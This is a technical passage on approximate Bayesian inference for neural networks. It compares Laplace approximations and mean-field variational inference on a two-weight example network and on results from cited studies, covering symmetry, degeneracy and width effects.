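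The term that the GGN drops from the Hessian is zero if the network fits every example perfectly or is linear in its weights. Immer and colleagues point out that a perfect fit is neither realistic nor desirable, which leaves linearity as the justification for dropping the term. The GGN is the exact Hessian of the linearised network, so a Gaussian built from it describes that network's posterior, and predictions should use the linearised network too.

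Using the GGN in the two-weight network changes the off-diagonal entry from 8 to 9 and the eigenvalues to 19 and 1. Only the prior now contributes curvature along the ridge, so the Gaussian is longer in that direction and sampled predictions are much worse, at 0.43 ± 0.77. Linearised predictions barely change, at 0.90 ± 0.31.

Immer and colleagues found the same pattern with a two-parameter classifier, 5·tanh(wx + b), when they compared the Gaussian with 100,000 HMC samples. The HMC samples had only positive values of w, but the Gaussian extended to negative values, which give predictions in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, the same effect cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 80.9% with its MAP weights to 21.7% with weights sampled from the Gaussian. Linearised predictions from the same Gaussian were 81.4% accurate.

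Compared with the MAP weights, the linearised predictions slightly improved the negative log-likelihood per image, from 0.605 to 0.601, but worsened the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.066 to 0.084. They were clearly better at telling CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers, raising the score from 0.792 to 0.843, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For accuracy and likelihood, linearising did little more than reverse the losses caused by sampling.

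Ritter, Botev and Barber made Laplace practical for modern networks in 2018, and they sampled from the original network. Their version reached 80.8% in the same comparison. Immer and colleagues attribute this to damping, an adjustment that adds curvature, which narrows the Gaussian. Damping keeps the samples near the MAP estimate, where the network is nearly linear, but the narrower Gaussian differs from the one the expansion gives.

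### Cheaper covariances

Even the GGN is too large to store for most networks. For ResNet-18, it would have more than 10^14 entries. There are several ways to shrink it:

- A diagonal approximation keeps one curvature per weight and drops all correlations.
- A Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) keeps correlations within each layer but not between layers. It writes a layer's block as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10^12 entries with two million.
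- A last-layer approximation fixes all other weights at their trained values. The network is linear in its last layer, so sampled and linearised predictions agree.
- A subnetwork approximation does the same with some other chosen subset of weights.
- A low-rank approximation keeps only the directions of highest curvature.

The two-weight network shows what some of these lose. Since each of its layers has a single weight, KFAC and the diagonal approximation coincide:

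| Covariance | Sampled slope | Linearised slope |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 0.68 ± 0.48 | 0.90 ± 0.32 |
| Full GGN | 0.43 ± 0.77 | 0.90 ± 0.31 |
| Diagonal or KFAC | 0.90 ± 0.44 | 0.90 ± 0.42 |
| Last layer only | 0.90 ± 0.30 | 0.90 ± 0.30 |
| Exact posterior | 0.84 ± 0.33 | – |

The diagonal version gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.32, which is too narrow, but it makes the slope too uncertain. In the true posterior, when one weight is large the other tends to be small, which keeps their product, the slope, stable. The diagonal version ignores this correlation. An approximation can therefore understate the uncertainty in the weights while overstating the uncertainty in the predictions.

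The last-layer result looks good because the network has a single input, so w2 alone can produce any slope. With more inputs, a last-layer approximation misses uncertainty about any input property that the trained features ignore. For example, suppose we observe y = 1 at (1, 0) with noise variance 0.1 in the two-input version of the network, f(x) = w2·(a1·x1 + a2·x2). The MAP estimate of a2 is zero, so the trained feature is zero at (0, 1) and the last-layer approximation gives no uncertainty there. Linearising over all the weights gives a variance of 0.90 at that point, and the exact value is about 1.26.

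Last-layer versions nonetheless do well in practice. Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations on standard image datasets. When they applied the approximation to an already trained network, using only the last layer usually beat using all the weights, which led to underfitting. KFAC balanced quality and speed well, and diagonal versions were significantly worse. Their software therefore defaults to a last-layer KFAC approximation with the GGN. This default added negligible computation to ordinary training and prediction, while deep ensembles, variational inference and a stochastic-gradient sampler needed two to five times as much computation as a single network.

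In their tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence on images from other datasets fell from 76.1% with the MAP weights to 69.0% with the default Laplace approximation. But the approximation barely improved how well the networks ranked images by unfamiliarity. The score for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones rose only from 92.1 to 92.2, while a deep ensemble reached 94.0.

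In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) compare several versions of the approximation in a small test on noisy samples of a sine curve. They tuned the prior precision and the noise level for predictive score. The full matrix gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.51 with linearised predictions and 3.44 with sampled ones. A low-rank matrix did about as well as the full one with linearised predictions (0.50). The diagonal version scored about 2.5 with either kind of prediction. The last-layer version scored best, at 0.45 with linearised predictions.

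The low-rank version of Weber and colleagues retains the prior's variance in the directions it drops. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, instead fix the weights at their trained values along those directions. Their method keeps the directions of highest curvature, which the data determine best, so it omits the directions with the most uncertainty. In a test with 1,000 training points on a one-dimensional curve, it kept 50 of 2,701 directions and used linearised predictions, and its nominal 95% intervals covered about 40% of held-out points.

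Edeling and Coveney's remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of training points, N. With 50 training points, two directions were then enough for 90% coverage, compared with 31 directions under the ordinary posterior. The result hardly changed with 1,000 training points. On a concrete-strength dataset with about a million weights, three directions were enough. But dividing by N gives the whole dataset the weight of a single observation, so the target distribution is much wider than the posterior. They also choose the number of directions by coverage on held-out data. The method may give useful intervals, but their coverage doesn't indicate how well it approximates the ordinary posterior.

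Restricted versions are well suited to fine-tuned language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices with relatively few entries. In 2023, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fits a KFAC Laplace approximation to the adapter weights alone. Multiplying B by a constant and dividing A by it leaves BA unchanged, which is the same kind of symmetry as in w1·w2. The adapter's posterior therefore also has curved ridges, and the argument for linearised predictions still applies.

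### Choosing the prior precision

Weight decay during training already implies a prior, but practitioners usually tune the prior precision again afterwards. They can choose the value that gives the best predictions on validation data, or the one that maximises the Laplace evidence, which needs no validation data. Daxberger and colleagues recommend maximising the evidence by default. When good hyperparameters are unknown, they suggest adjusting the precision along with the weights during training.

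For the two-weight network with prior precision α, the evidence from both peaks is

1.26 · √(α/(10 − α)) · exp(−α + α²/20)

for α below 10. It has a local maximum at α = 0.56, which corresponds to a prior variance of about 1.8.

Maximising the evidence and optimising the predictive score can give quite different values. Using the full matrix and linearised predictions, Weber and colleagues obtained a negative log-likelihood of 0.90 when they maximised the evidence and 0.51 when they optimised the predictive score directly. The evidence takes less computation because it does not require inverting the matrix.

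Changing the prior precision after training changes the posterior, so the trained weights are usually no longer at a peak. A Laplace approximation with the retuned prior and an HMC run with the original prior therefore approximate different posteriors, and the distance between them reflects both the approximation error and the change of prior.

### Degenerate points

The formula for the evidence above also goes to infinity as α approaches 10, because the two peaks merge at the origin and one eigenvalue of the Hessian, 20 − 2α, reaches zero. The exact evidence at α = 10 is 0.013, so the expansion breaks down when the curvature vanishes. The spurious values exceed the local maximum only when α is within about 0.02 of 10, so an optimiser that starts at 1 would not find them.

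A simpler failure occurs when the data favour a slope of zero. Return to standard normal priors and observe y = 0 at x = 1. Now

U(w1, w2) = (w1·w2)²/(2σ²) + (w1² + w2²)/2

up to a constant. The MAP estimate is the origin. The first term is of fourth order in the weights, so it contributes nothing to the Hessian, which is the identity matrix whatever the noise variance σ². The Laplace approximation to the posterior is therefore just the prior, even though the data rule out most of it. The true posterior forms a cross along the two axes, where one weight is near zero and the other is free.

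The exact evidence in this case is exp(σ²/4)·K0(σ²/4)/(2π), with the same Bessel function K0 as before:

| | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace evidence | 1.26 | 12.6 |
| Exact evidence | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| Sampled slope | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |
| Linearised slope | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Exact slope | 0 ± 0.23 | 0 ± 0.028 |

A hundred observations of zero with noise variance 0.1 determine the slope as precisely as one observation with variance 0.001. More data therefore make the Laplace estimate of the evidence worse, raising it from twice the exact value to more than nine times. Linearising the network doesn't help, because the derivatives of the slope with respect to the weights are zero at the origin, so the linearised network has no uncertainty. An adapter on a language model would have the same problem if the fine-tuning data required no correction and weight decay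 pulled both B and A to zero.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, replaces the Hessian with a direct measure of volume. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain it as follows. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

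The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. At an ordinary minimum with d weights, λ = d/2, m = 1 and the Hessian determines the constant c. At a degenerate point, λ is smaller than d/2, so the volume shrinks more slowly as the loss threshold decreases.

In the example, the loss is proportional to (w1·w2)². If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the fraction of the square's area where (w1·w2)² is below ε is √ε·(1 + ½log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ reduces this fraction from 5.6% to 0.8%, a factor of seven. For an ordinary quadratic minimum with two weights, the factor would be 100.

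The evidence depends on the same exponent. With n examples, most of the posterior lies where the average loss is within roughly 1/n of its minimum, so the evidence divided by the best likelihood shrinks like n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). This ratio is 0.49 after one observation of zero and 0.11 after 100, but the Laplace approximation gives 1 in both cases.

The Laplace approximation can still work when the loss is degenerate. With y = 1, the likelihood is also flat, this time along a hyperbola, and λ is again ½, though with m = 1. The prior density peaks at one point on each branch and supplies curvature along it, so the Laplace evidence stays close to the exact value even with zero noise (0.147 against 0.134). The approximation fails at y = 0 because the two flat lines cross at the MAP estimate, and a single Gaussian cannot fit the resulting cross shape.

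Calculating λ exactly is intractable for most networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling near the trained weights. They test the samplers on deep linear networks, for which exact values are known.

### Error bounds in high dimension

When the posterior has a single ordinary peak, theory can say how much data the approximation needs. The usual measure of error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, bound it with quantities that a user can compute. Apart from terms that shrink exponentially with n in ordinary models, the bound is

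(√3/4) · tr(A⁻¹) · M / √(n(λ_min − δM))

Here A is the Hessian divided by n, λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue, and M bounds the third derivatives of U/n within a distance δ of the MAP estimate. The trace sums one term per weight, so the bound grows as d/√n if the other quantities stay fixed. They also bound the errors in the posterior mean and covariance, which a bound on total variation does not control.

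*The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) shows that the d/√n bound on the approximation's error can't be improved in general, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. In a logistic regression model, the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation is at least a constant times d/√n, so an accurate approximation requires n to be much larger than d².

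Her analysis also gives a correction for skewness. It multiplies the Gaussian density by 1 + S, where S is a cubic polynomial built from the third derivatives of U at the peak. In the two-weight network, S equals −10 × 0.949·(u1 + u2)·u1·u2, where u1 and u2 are the distances of the weights from the peak. The correction moves the mean of the sampled slope from 0.68 to 0.844, close to the exact 0.84. But 1 + S is negative for some weights, so the corrected density is not a probability distribution, and here it gives the slope a negative variance. The correction works for some averages, but it can't be used to draw ordinary samples when the posterior is this far from Gaussian.

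Laplace estimates of the evidence can stay accurate in higher dimensions if one adds correction terms. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) expands the log evidence in powers of 1/n. The plain Laplace formula has an error of order d²/n, adding one term reduces this to d³/n², and adding two reduces it to d⁴/n³. With a thousand weights, the error is small when n is well above a million for the plain formula, about 32,000 with one extra term, and 10,000 with two. Extra terms help only if n is well above d, because otherwise the posterior does not concentrate around its peak. In the two-weight network, the first extra term changes the two-peak estimate from 0.163 to 0.148, slightly closer to 0.154.

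These theorems do not cover ordinary networks. Kasprzak and colleagues assume a unique MAP estimate and a unique maximum of the likelihood. The two-weight network has two MAP estimates, and its likelihood is maximal at every point on a hyperbola. A Gaussian at one of the two posterior peaks misses half the probability, so its total variation distance from the posterior is at least about 0.5. In directions that the data leave undetermined, only the prior contributes curvature, so λ_min shrinks as 1/n and the bound no longer becomes small.

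The size condition fails as well. With about 270,000 weights and 40,960 images, the ResNet-20 in the CIFAR-10 run has a d²/n of nearly two million. A last-layer approximation comes closer to meeting the conditions. Its posterior has a single peak, and with 650 weights d²/n is about 10. That is still too large for the plain Gaussian, but d/n is only 0.016, so the expansion of Katsevich and Katsevich could apply. A full-network Laplace approximation could still predict well, because total variation in weight space counts missing symmetric copies as errors even though they make the same predictions.

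### Coordinates and geometric variants

The Laplace approximation also depends on how we parameterize the model. When we fitted the Gaussian to the posterior over the weights and sampled from it, we got 0.68 ± 0.48 for the slope. If we instead fit it to the posterior density of the slope, the peak is at 0.85 and the curvature gives a standard deviation of 0.32, which is almost exactly right.

Even with the coordinates fixed, two weight settings that compute the same function can lead to different approximations. Suppose the optimiser stops at (2, 0.45), where the slope is also 0.9. Sampling from the GGN Gaussian there gives a mean slope of 0.69, compared with 0.43 at the balanced peak. The linearised prediction is 0.90 ± 0.31 at both points, so linearising also removes most of the dependence on where the optimiser stops.

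Several methods try to bend the Gaussian to fit the posterior rather than linearise the network. Bergamin and colleagues developed Riemannian Laplace, which treats weight space as a curved surface on which a move is longer if it changes the loss. A draw from the Gaussian sets a starting direction and speed, and the method then follows a geodesic, the surface's equivalent of a straight line, to reach the sample. Near the peak of the two-weight posterior, such a path would tend to follow the ridge round its bend. Each sample requires solving a differential equation numerically, with repeated evaluations of the loss gradient.

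In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) avoid the differential equation. They start many copies of the network at the trained weights and give each a random direction. Each copy repeatedly takes a small step in its direction, then a few steps of gradient descent to return to low loss. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, then learns coordinates in which these curved paths are straight, so new samples need no further descent. Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic report better-calibrated uncertainty than Gaussian approximations give, especially on real datasets. But the method spreads its samples evenly between the start and end of each path, so their spread depends on the number and size of the steps, not on the posterior's density. Better calibration therefore doesn't show that the samples follow the posterior more closely.

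Approximating the predictive distribution directly is another way to avoid dealing with the shape of weight space. In *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) add the model's own prediction to the training data and refit. The predictive density at that point is the evidence with the extra observation divided by the evidence without it. They estimate this ratio from the changes in log-likelihood, log-prior and curvature. A second version skips the refitting to save computation. On simulated and real regression tasks, both versions gave better-calibrated predictions than classical Laplace.

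Their derivation expands only the likelihood and treats the prior as constant near the expansion point, so it works only if the likelihood's curvature matrix is invertible. In the two-weight network, that matrix is singular at every best fit because the likelihood is constant along the hyperbola. Approximating predictions directly avoids sampling weights, but the curvature term still requires a way to handle directions with zero curvature.

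## Fitting a variational approximation

Variational inference (VI) usually fits a Gaussian too, but it searches for the one closest to the posterior instead of relying on the curvature at a single point. The most common version, mean-field VI, treats the weights as independent, so it fits a mean and a standard deviation for each one. Hinton and van Camp introduced this version for neural networks in 1993.

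### The evidence lower bound

VI measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximation q to the posterior:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

Here E_q means an average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It cannot be computed directly because p(w | D) contains the unknown evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way round this. For every w,

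log p(D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(w | D)

Adding and subtracting log q(w) and averaging over q gives

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log q(w)] + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which contains only known quantities. The log evidence on the left exceeds the ELBO by exactly the KL divergence. Since the log evidence does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

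The ELBO can also be written as

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term measures how well networks drawn from q fit the data. The second penalizes q for moving away from the prior, and it explains most of the failures described below.

### Gradients from random draws

To maximise the ELBO by gradient ascent, one needs the derivative of an average with respect to the distribution it is taken over. The reparameterised gradient gets this by writing each weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The randomness then no longer depends on μ and σ, and ordinary backpropagation applies. With g for the derivative of log p(D | w) + log p(w) with respect to the weight,

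∂ELBO/∂μ = E[g]

∂ELBO/∂σ = E[ε·g] + 1/σ

The 1/σ term comes from −log q(w) and stops the distribution from shrinking to a point. In practice, one or a few draws replace the averages, and the log-likelihood of a batch of examples, scaled up to the size of the dataset, replaces the full log-likelihood.

These estimates are noisy. In the two-weight network with both means at 0.9 and both standard deviations at 0.3, a draw at (1.2, 0.6) gives a gradient of 0.48 for the mean of w1, a draw at (1.2, 1.2) gives −6.48, and the average over all draws is zero. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* gives one reason the noise gets worse in large networks. Almost all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from the mean. With a million weights and a standard deviation of 0.01 each, the draws lie about 10 units from the mean, give or take 0.007.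 The thesis proposes a "radial" distribution that puts more draws near the mean.

### Mean-field VI on the two-weight network

For the two-weight network, the ELBO has a formula. If w1 and w2 are independent Gaussians with means m1 and m2 and variances v1 and v2, the average squared error is

E_q[(1 − w1·w2)²] = 1 − 2·m1·m2 + (m1² + v1)(m2² + v2)

Setting the derivatives of the ELBO to zero gives

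1/v1 = 1 + 10(m2² + v2)

m1 = 10·v1·m2

and the same equations with the weights swapped. With equal means and variances, the second equation gives v = 0.1, and the first then gives m² = 0.8. Each weight therefore has mean 0.894 (or −0.894 at the mirror peak) and variance 0.1. The average log-likelihood is −0.82 and the divergence from the prior is 2.20, so the ELBO is −3.02. The log evidence is −1.87, which leaves a gap of 1.15.

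The solution sits on one peak because the fit minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which averages over draws from q and so becomes large if q puts probability where the posterior has little. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks would also cover the low-density region between them. The best mean-field Gaussian centred on the origin has an ELBO of −5.71. Minimising KL(posterior ‖ q) instead would match the posterior's means and variances, giving each weight mean zero and variance 1.26, and a slope of 0 ± 1.26.

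Missing a peak adds comparatively little to the divergence. If q perfectly matched one of two peaks that each hold half the probability, the posterior density there would be half of q's, and the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69. In general, a perfect fit to a region holding a fraction π of the posterior has a divergence of log(1/π). In the earlier ReLU example, the divergence would be 0.21 for a fit to the side with 81% of the probability and 1.66 for a fit to the side with 19%. Comparing the ELBOs of two runs would show which had found the larger side, but neither run would find the other side on its own.

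Of the gap of 1.15, then, 0.69 comes from the missing peak and 0.46 from the shape of the fit. The missing peak has no effect on predictions here, but the shape does:

| | Each weight (positive side) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field VI | 0.89 ± 0.32 | 0.80 ± 0.41 |
| Exact posterior | 1.00 ± 0.51 | 0.84 ± 0.33 |

Like the diagonal Laplace approximation, mean-field VI underestimates the uncertainty in the weights and overestimates the uncertainty in the slope. The first error follows from the equation for v1, whose right-hand side is the curvature in w1 with w2 held fixed, averaged over w2. Mean-field VI therefore gives w1 roughly the width it would have if w2 were known, and leaves out how both weights vary together along the ridge.

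Mean-field VI gives each weight an independent variance of 0.1, so its variance is 0.1 in every direction. The Laplace approximation at the peak has a variance of 0.5 along the ridge and 0.056 across it. Mean-field VI is therefore too narrow along the ridge, where the slope hardly changes, and too wide across it, where the slope changes fastest, which makes the slope too uncertain.

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can fit both directions. It reaches an ELBO of −2.80 and gives a slope of 0.85 ± 0.35, close to the exact result. Samples from the full Laplace approximation gave 0.68 ± 0.48. VI does better with the same family because it accounts for the bend in the ridge. It reduces the variance along the ridge to 0.21, which keeps most draws where the ridge is nearly straight.

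A loose bound also distorts the choice of prior. Many practitioners tune the prior by maximising the ELBO instead of the evidence, but the gap between the two changes with the prior, so they can have their maxima at different priors. In the two-weight network, the mean-field ELBO peaks at a prior variance of 0.89, whereas the Laplace evidence peaks at about 1.8. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) shows the same bias in a linear regression with 12 features. VI with a full covariance recovered the true prior standard deviation of 0.155, while mean-field VI gave 0.092.

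### Uncertainty between clusters of data

If the training data form two separate clusters, many functions fit both clusters but differ between them, so the predictions should be less certain there. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) traces this uncertainty in a small ReLU network to kinks whose position varies from one HMC sample to the next. If a kink moves, other weights must change for the function to still fit the data, so the weights have to depend on each other.

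Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that mean-field Gaussians cannot represent this in a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and a point r on the line closer to the origin than either. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

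The same bound holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. If the network's predictions have very little uncertainty at both clusters, they must also have very little at the points between them where the bound applies.

The proof splits the variance of the output into two parts. The first comes from the output weights, with the hidden weights held fixed. Because the output weights are independent, this part is a sum of terms, each a positive number times the square of a ReLU. Each term is convex in the input, so the sum is too, and a convex function cannot be higher between two points than at both of them. Correlated output weights would add negative terms, and the argument would fail. The second part is the variance of the mean output as the hidden weights vary. It need not be convex, but independence makes it a weighted sum of the variances of single units, which satisfy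 the bound. The theorem depends only on the approximating family, so it holds for any prior or optimiser and also covers sampled predictions from a diagonal Laplace approximation. For dropout, which some researchers interpret as a form of VI, the whole variance is convex if the inputs are not dropped.

Foong and colleagues then checked that the exact posterior behaves differently. With 50 hidden units and two clusters of data, HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave nearly identical results, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field VI was as confident between the clusters as at them.

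Two hidden layers remove the limitation in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough mean-field ReLU network of this depth can match any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function on a bounded region. Their construction gives the last hidden layer two units and makes all earlier weights almost deterministic. One unit computes the desired mean, and the other computes the desired standard deviation. The second unit's output weight has mean zero and variance one, so the unit adds noise with that standard deviation to the output.

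Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, go further and argue that depth can replace correlations between weights. Products of independent weights can be correlated if they share a factor. In the two-input network f(x) = w2·(a1·x1 + a2·x2), the two slopes have covariance Var(w2)·E[a1]·E[a2], even if all three weights are independent. They prove that, with three layers of weights and no activation functions, every pair of entries in the overall matrix can be correlated. A Gaussian with Kronecker-factored covariance is a special case, in which the outer two matrices are fixed and the middle one has independent entries. They extend part of the result to piecewise-linear activations by treating the network as linear near a given input, provided the activation is not constantly zero over any interval.

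They also prove that two hidden layers are enough to match the full predictive density at each input, not only its mean and variance. The proof uses a standard way to sample from a distribution, which is to apply its inverse cumulative distribution function to a uniform random number. The first layer supplies the randomness, and a very wide second layer approximates the inverse function for each input.

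These results show only that a good approximation exists, and the ELBO may be higher for a worse one. Foong and colleagues tested this by starting the optimisation from mean-field distributions that already had the right uncertainty between clusters, and found that maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. In their deeper networks, mean-field VI often understated the standard deviation between clusters by a factor of ten. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may require a very wide network and very small weight variances, both of which can lower the ELBO.

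Farquhar and colleagues' experiments are more favourable to mean-field VI, but they compare approximations in weight space, not predictions. They drew samples with NUTS from networks of about 1,000 weights and varying depth, then fitted a full-covariance Gaussian and a diagonal one to a single peak. The diagonal Gaussian fitted much worse in shallow networks, but the gap shrank quickly with depth. As the two-weight network shows, though, errors in weight space are only loosely tied to errors in prediction. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* does compare predictions. A mean-field network with three layers showed considerable uncertainty between clusters, unlike one with a single layer, but still less than HMC. In practice, depth seems to help somewhat, but less than the theorems allow.

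The shortfall matters when the uncertainty guides a decision. Foong and colleagues used it to choose 50 training points, one at a time, from a dataset on naval engines whose inputs form clusters. They measured the root-mean-square error on test data, where always predicting the average would score about 1:

| Method | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process, 1 hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
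| Mean-field VI, 1 hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field VI, 4 hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The one-layer mean-field network never selected points from the clusters nearest the origin, which is where the theorem limits its uncertainty.

### Wide networks return to the prior

In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that mean-field VI fails completely in some networks as their width grows. They assume a fully connected network, standard normal priors, layers scaled by 1/√M for width M, Gaussian noise of fixed variance, and an odd activation function (φ(−z) = −φ(z)) such as tanh. For any fixed dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation then converge to those of the prior as M grows. The exact posterior converges to a Gaussian process posterior, which does fit the data.

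The two-weight network shows the mechanism if we widen it to

f(x) = (1/√M)·(sum of w1k·w2k over M hidden units)·x

Because the weights are independent under q, a mean slope of s requires the products of their means to add up to √M·s. Means that large make the divergence from the prior at least √M·s. Moving from the prior to a perfect fit improves the average log-likelihood by at most (1 + 1)/(2 × 0.1) = 10 at any width, so the mean slope cannot exceed 10/√M. Solving the mean-field equations shows that the mean slope collapses sooner than this bound suggests and is exactly zero from 81 hidden units onward. At 81 units the approximation gives a slope of 0 ± 0.90, whereas the exact posterior is close to its infinite-width limit of 0.91 ± 0.30.

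The exact posterior avoids this penalty because its weights are correlated. The correlation between each unit's two weights is only about 0.9/√M, but together the correlations across M units produce the right slope. A Gaussian with such correlations would have a divergence of about 0.4 for the same mean slope, however wide the network.

Coker and colleagues' general proof has the same structure:

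1. They bound the difference between the mean predictions of q and the prior by a multiple of KL(q ‖ prior)/√M for one hidden layer. Oddness is needed here because it makes the average activation zero when the weight means are zero. A similar bound holds for the variance and for deeper networks.
2. The best q has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its divergence from the prior therefore cannot exceed the possible gain in fit, which does not grow with width.
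3. As the predictions approach the prior's, the gain in fit goes to zero, so the divergence must go to zero too.

Wide mean-field networks whose activations are not odd functions can avoid converging to the prior. ReLU units have a positive average output under the prior, so giving each of the M output weights a mean of 1/√M changes the function by an amount that doesn't depend on M, and adds only ½ in total to the KL divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a dataset that a wide mean-field ReLU network fits. On the ordinary datasets they tried, ReLU networks still fitted less well as they got wider, though not always because they approached the prior.

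The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict failure at the widths people normally use. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of zero once the width passed 1,000. The theorem is consistent with the universality results, because a wide, deep network can have a good mean-field approximation that does not maximise the ELBO.

### The effect of symmetries

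In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022), Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues connect this collapse to symmetry. They compare a mean-field Gaussian q with a mixture that averages q over every transformation that leaves the likelihood unchanged. Both give the same average log-likelihood, provided the transformations preserve volume and are compatible with the prior, as permutations are. The mixture's ELBO is higher by KL(q ‖ mixture), which they call the invariance gap.

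For the two-weight network, the mixture contains q and its mirror image, and the gap is the log 2 found above. For the layer of ten tanh units, the gap is again 22 if the copies are well separated. The gap shrinks to zero as q approaches the prior, because the prior is already symmetric. Maximising the ordinary ELBO therefore favours approximations closer to the prior than maximising the mixture's ELBO would, whereas a constant gap would not affect which q is best.

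In the two-weight network, the mean-field slope is 1 − 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. At σ² = 0.5 it reaches zero, although the exact posterior mean of the slope is still about 0.44. Maximising the mixture's ELBO at the same noise level gives a mean slope of about 0.4. The mixture and a single component of it make identical predictions, so the whole improvement comes from maximising the mixture's ELBO instead of the mean-field ELBO.

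Continuous symmetries have a similar effect on the variance. Kurle and colleagues study a linear model that predicts the average of K weights, each with prior variance proportional to K, so that the prior on the prediction is the same for every K. Changing the weights without changing their sum doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prediction has prior variance 1, its exact posterior variance after one observation with noise variance 0.1 is 0.09. Mean-field VI gives the correct mean, but its variance for the prediction rises from 0.09 with one weight to 0.91 with a hundred, close to the prior variance.

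Copies can also be so close together that a fitted Gaussian covers more than one. A wide layer is likely to contain two units with similar weights, and swapping them barely changes the weight vector. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. A Gaussian that covers two copies also covers the low-probability region between them. Ober shows this kind of error by fitting one Gaussian to a single-weight posterior whose shape depends on a constant c. The predictions were nearly exact at c = 0.4 and c = 1.5, but clearly wrong at c = 1.2, where the Gaussian put much of its probability in regions where the posterior has almost none.

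*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* proposes a remedy that averages the mean-field distribution over all permutations and trains on the resulting ELBO. The number of permutations is enormous, but the averaged distribution is symmetric, which simplifies the calculation.

### Measuring the divergence

The gap between the log evidence and the ELBO is exactly the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, so it can be measured by estimating both quantities. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, did this for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. They drew a function from the prior, evaluated it at 21 to 42 random inputs and added noise with standard deviation 0.1. They estimated the evidence from 10 million prior draws, and each ELBO from 10,000 draws from the approximation. They repeated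 the comparison at 40 assumed noise levels between 0.01 and 10, with four training runs per method.

Four of the methods used Gaussians with increasingly rich covariance. Mean-field treats all weights as independent, and the other three allow correlations within each unit, within each layer, or across the whole network. The remaining methods build the approximation layer by layer. They draw the first layer's weights, fit the next layer by exact Bayesian linear regression given that draw, and repeat this for each later layer. The regression requires a target for every hidden unit, so these methods learn artificial targets, called pseudo-observations. Ober and Aitchison (2021) attach them to a small set of learned inputs, while Rochussen and Fortuin train a second network to produce them from each data point.

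Rochussen and Fortuin's method came close to the true posterior. All methods had larger divergences at lower noise levels, and the Gaussian methods worsened most. For those, the ELBO was highest at noise levels above the true 0.1, so using it to choose the noise level would lead to an overestimate. The Gaussian with correlations across the whole network did very poorly. Its family contains all the simpler Gaussians, so its best member can't be worse than they are, and the optimisation must have failed to find it.

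At the lowest noise levels, the absolute divergences are probably too small. Few of the 10 million prior draws would fit 21 or more points to within 0.01, and prior sampling then usually underestimates the evidence. This error doesn't affect the ranking, because every method is compared with the same evidence estimate, so the difference between two divergences depends only on the difference between their ELBOs.

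Rochussen and Fortuin suggest that the layerwise methods do well because each layer, given the one before, faces only one peak. The two-weight network supports this. If w1 keeps its prior and w2 has its exact Gaussian given w1, the sign of w2 follows the sign of w1, and the approximation covers both peaks:

| Approximation | ELBO | Divergence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
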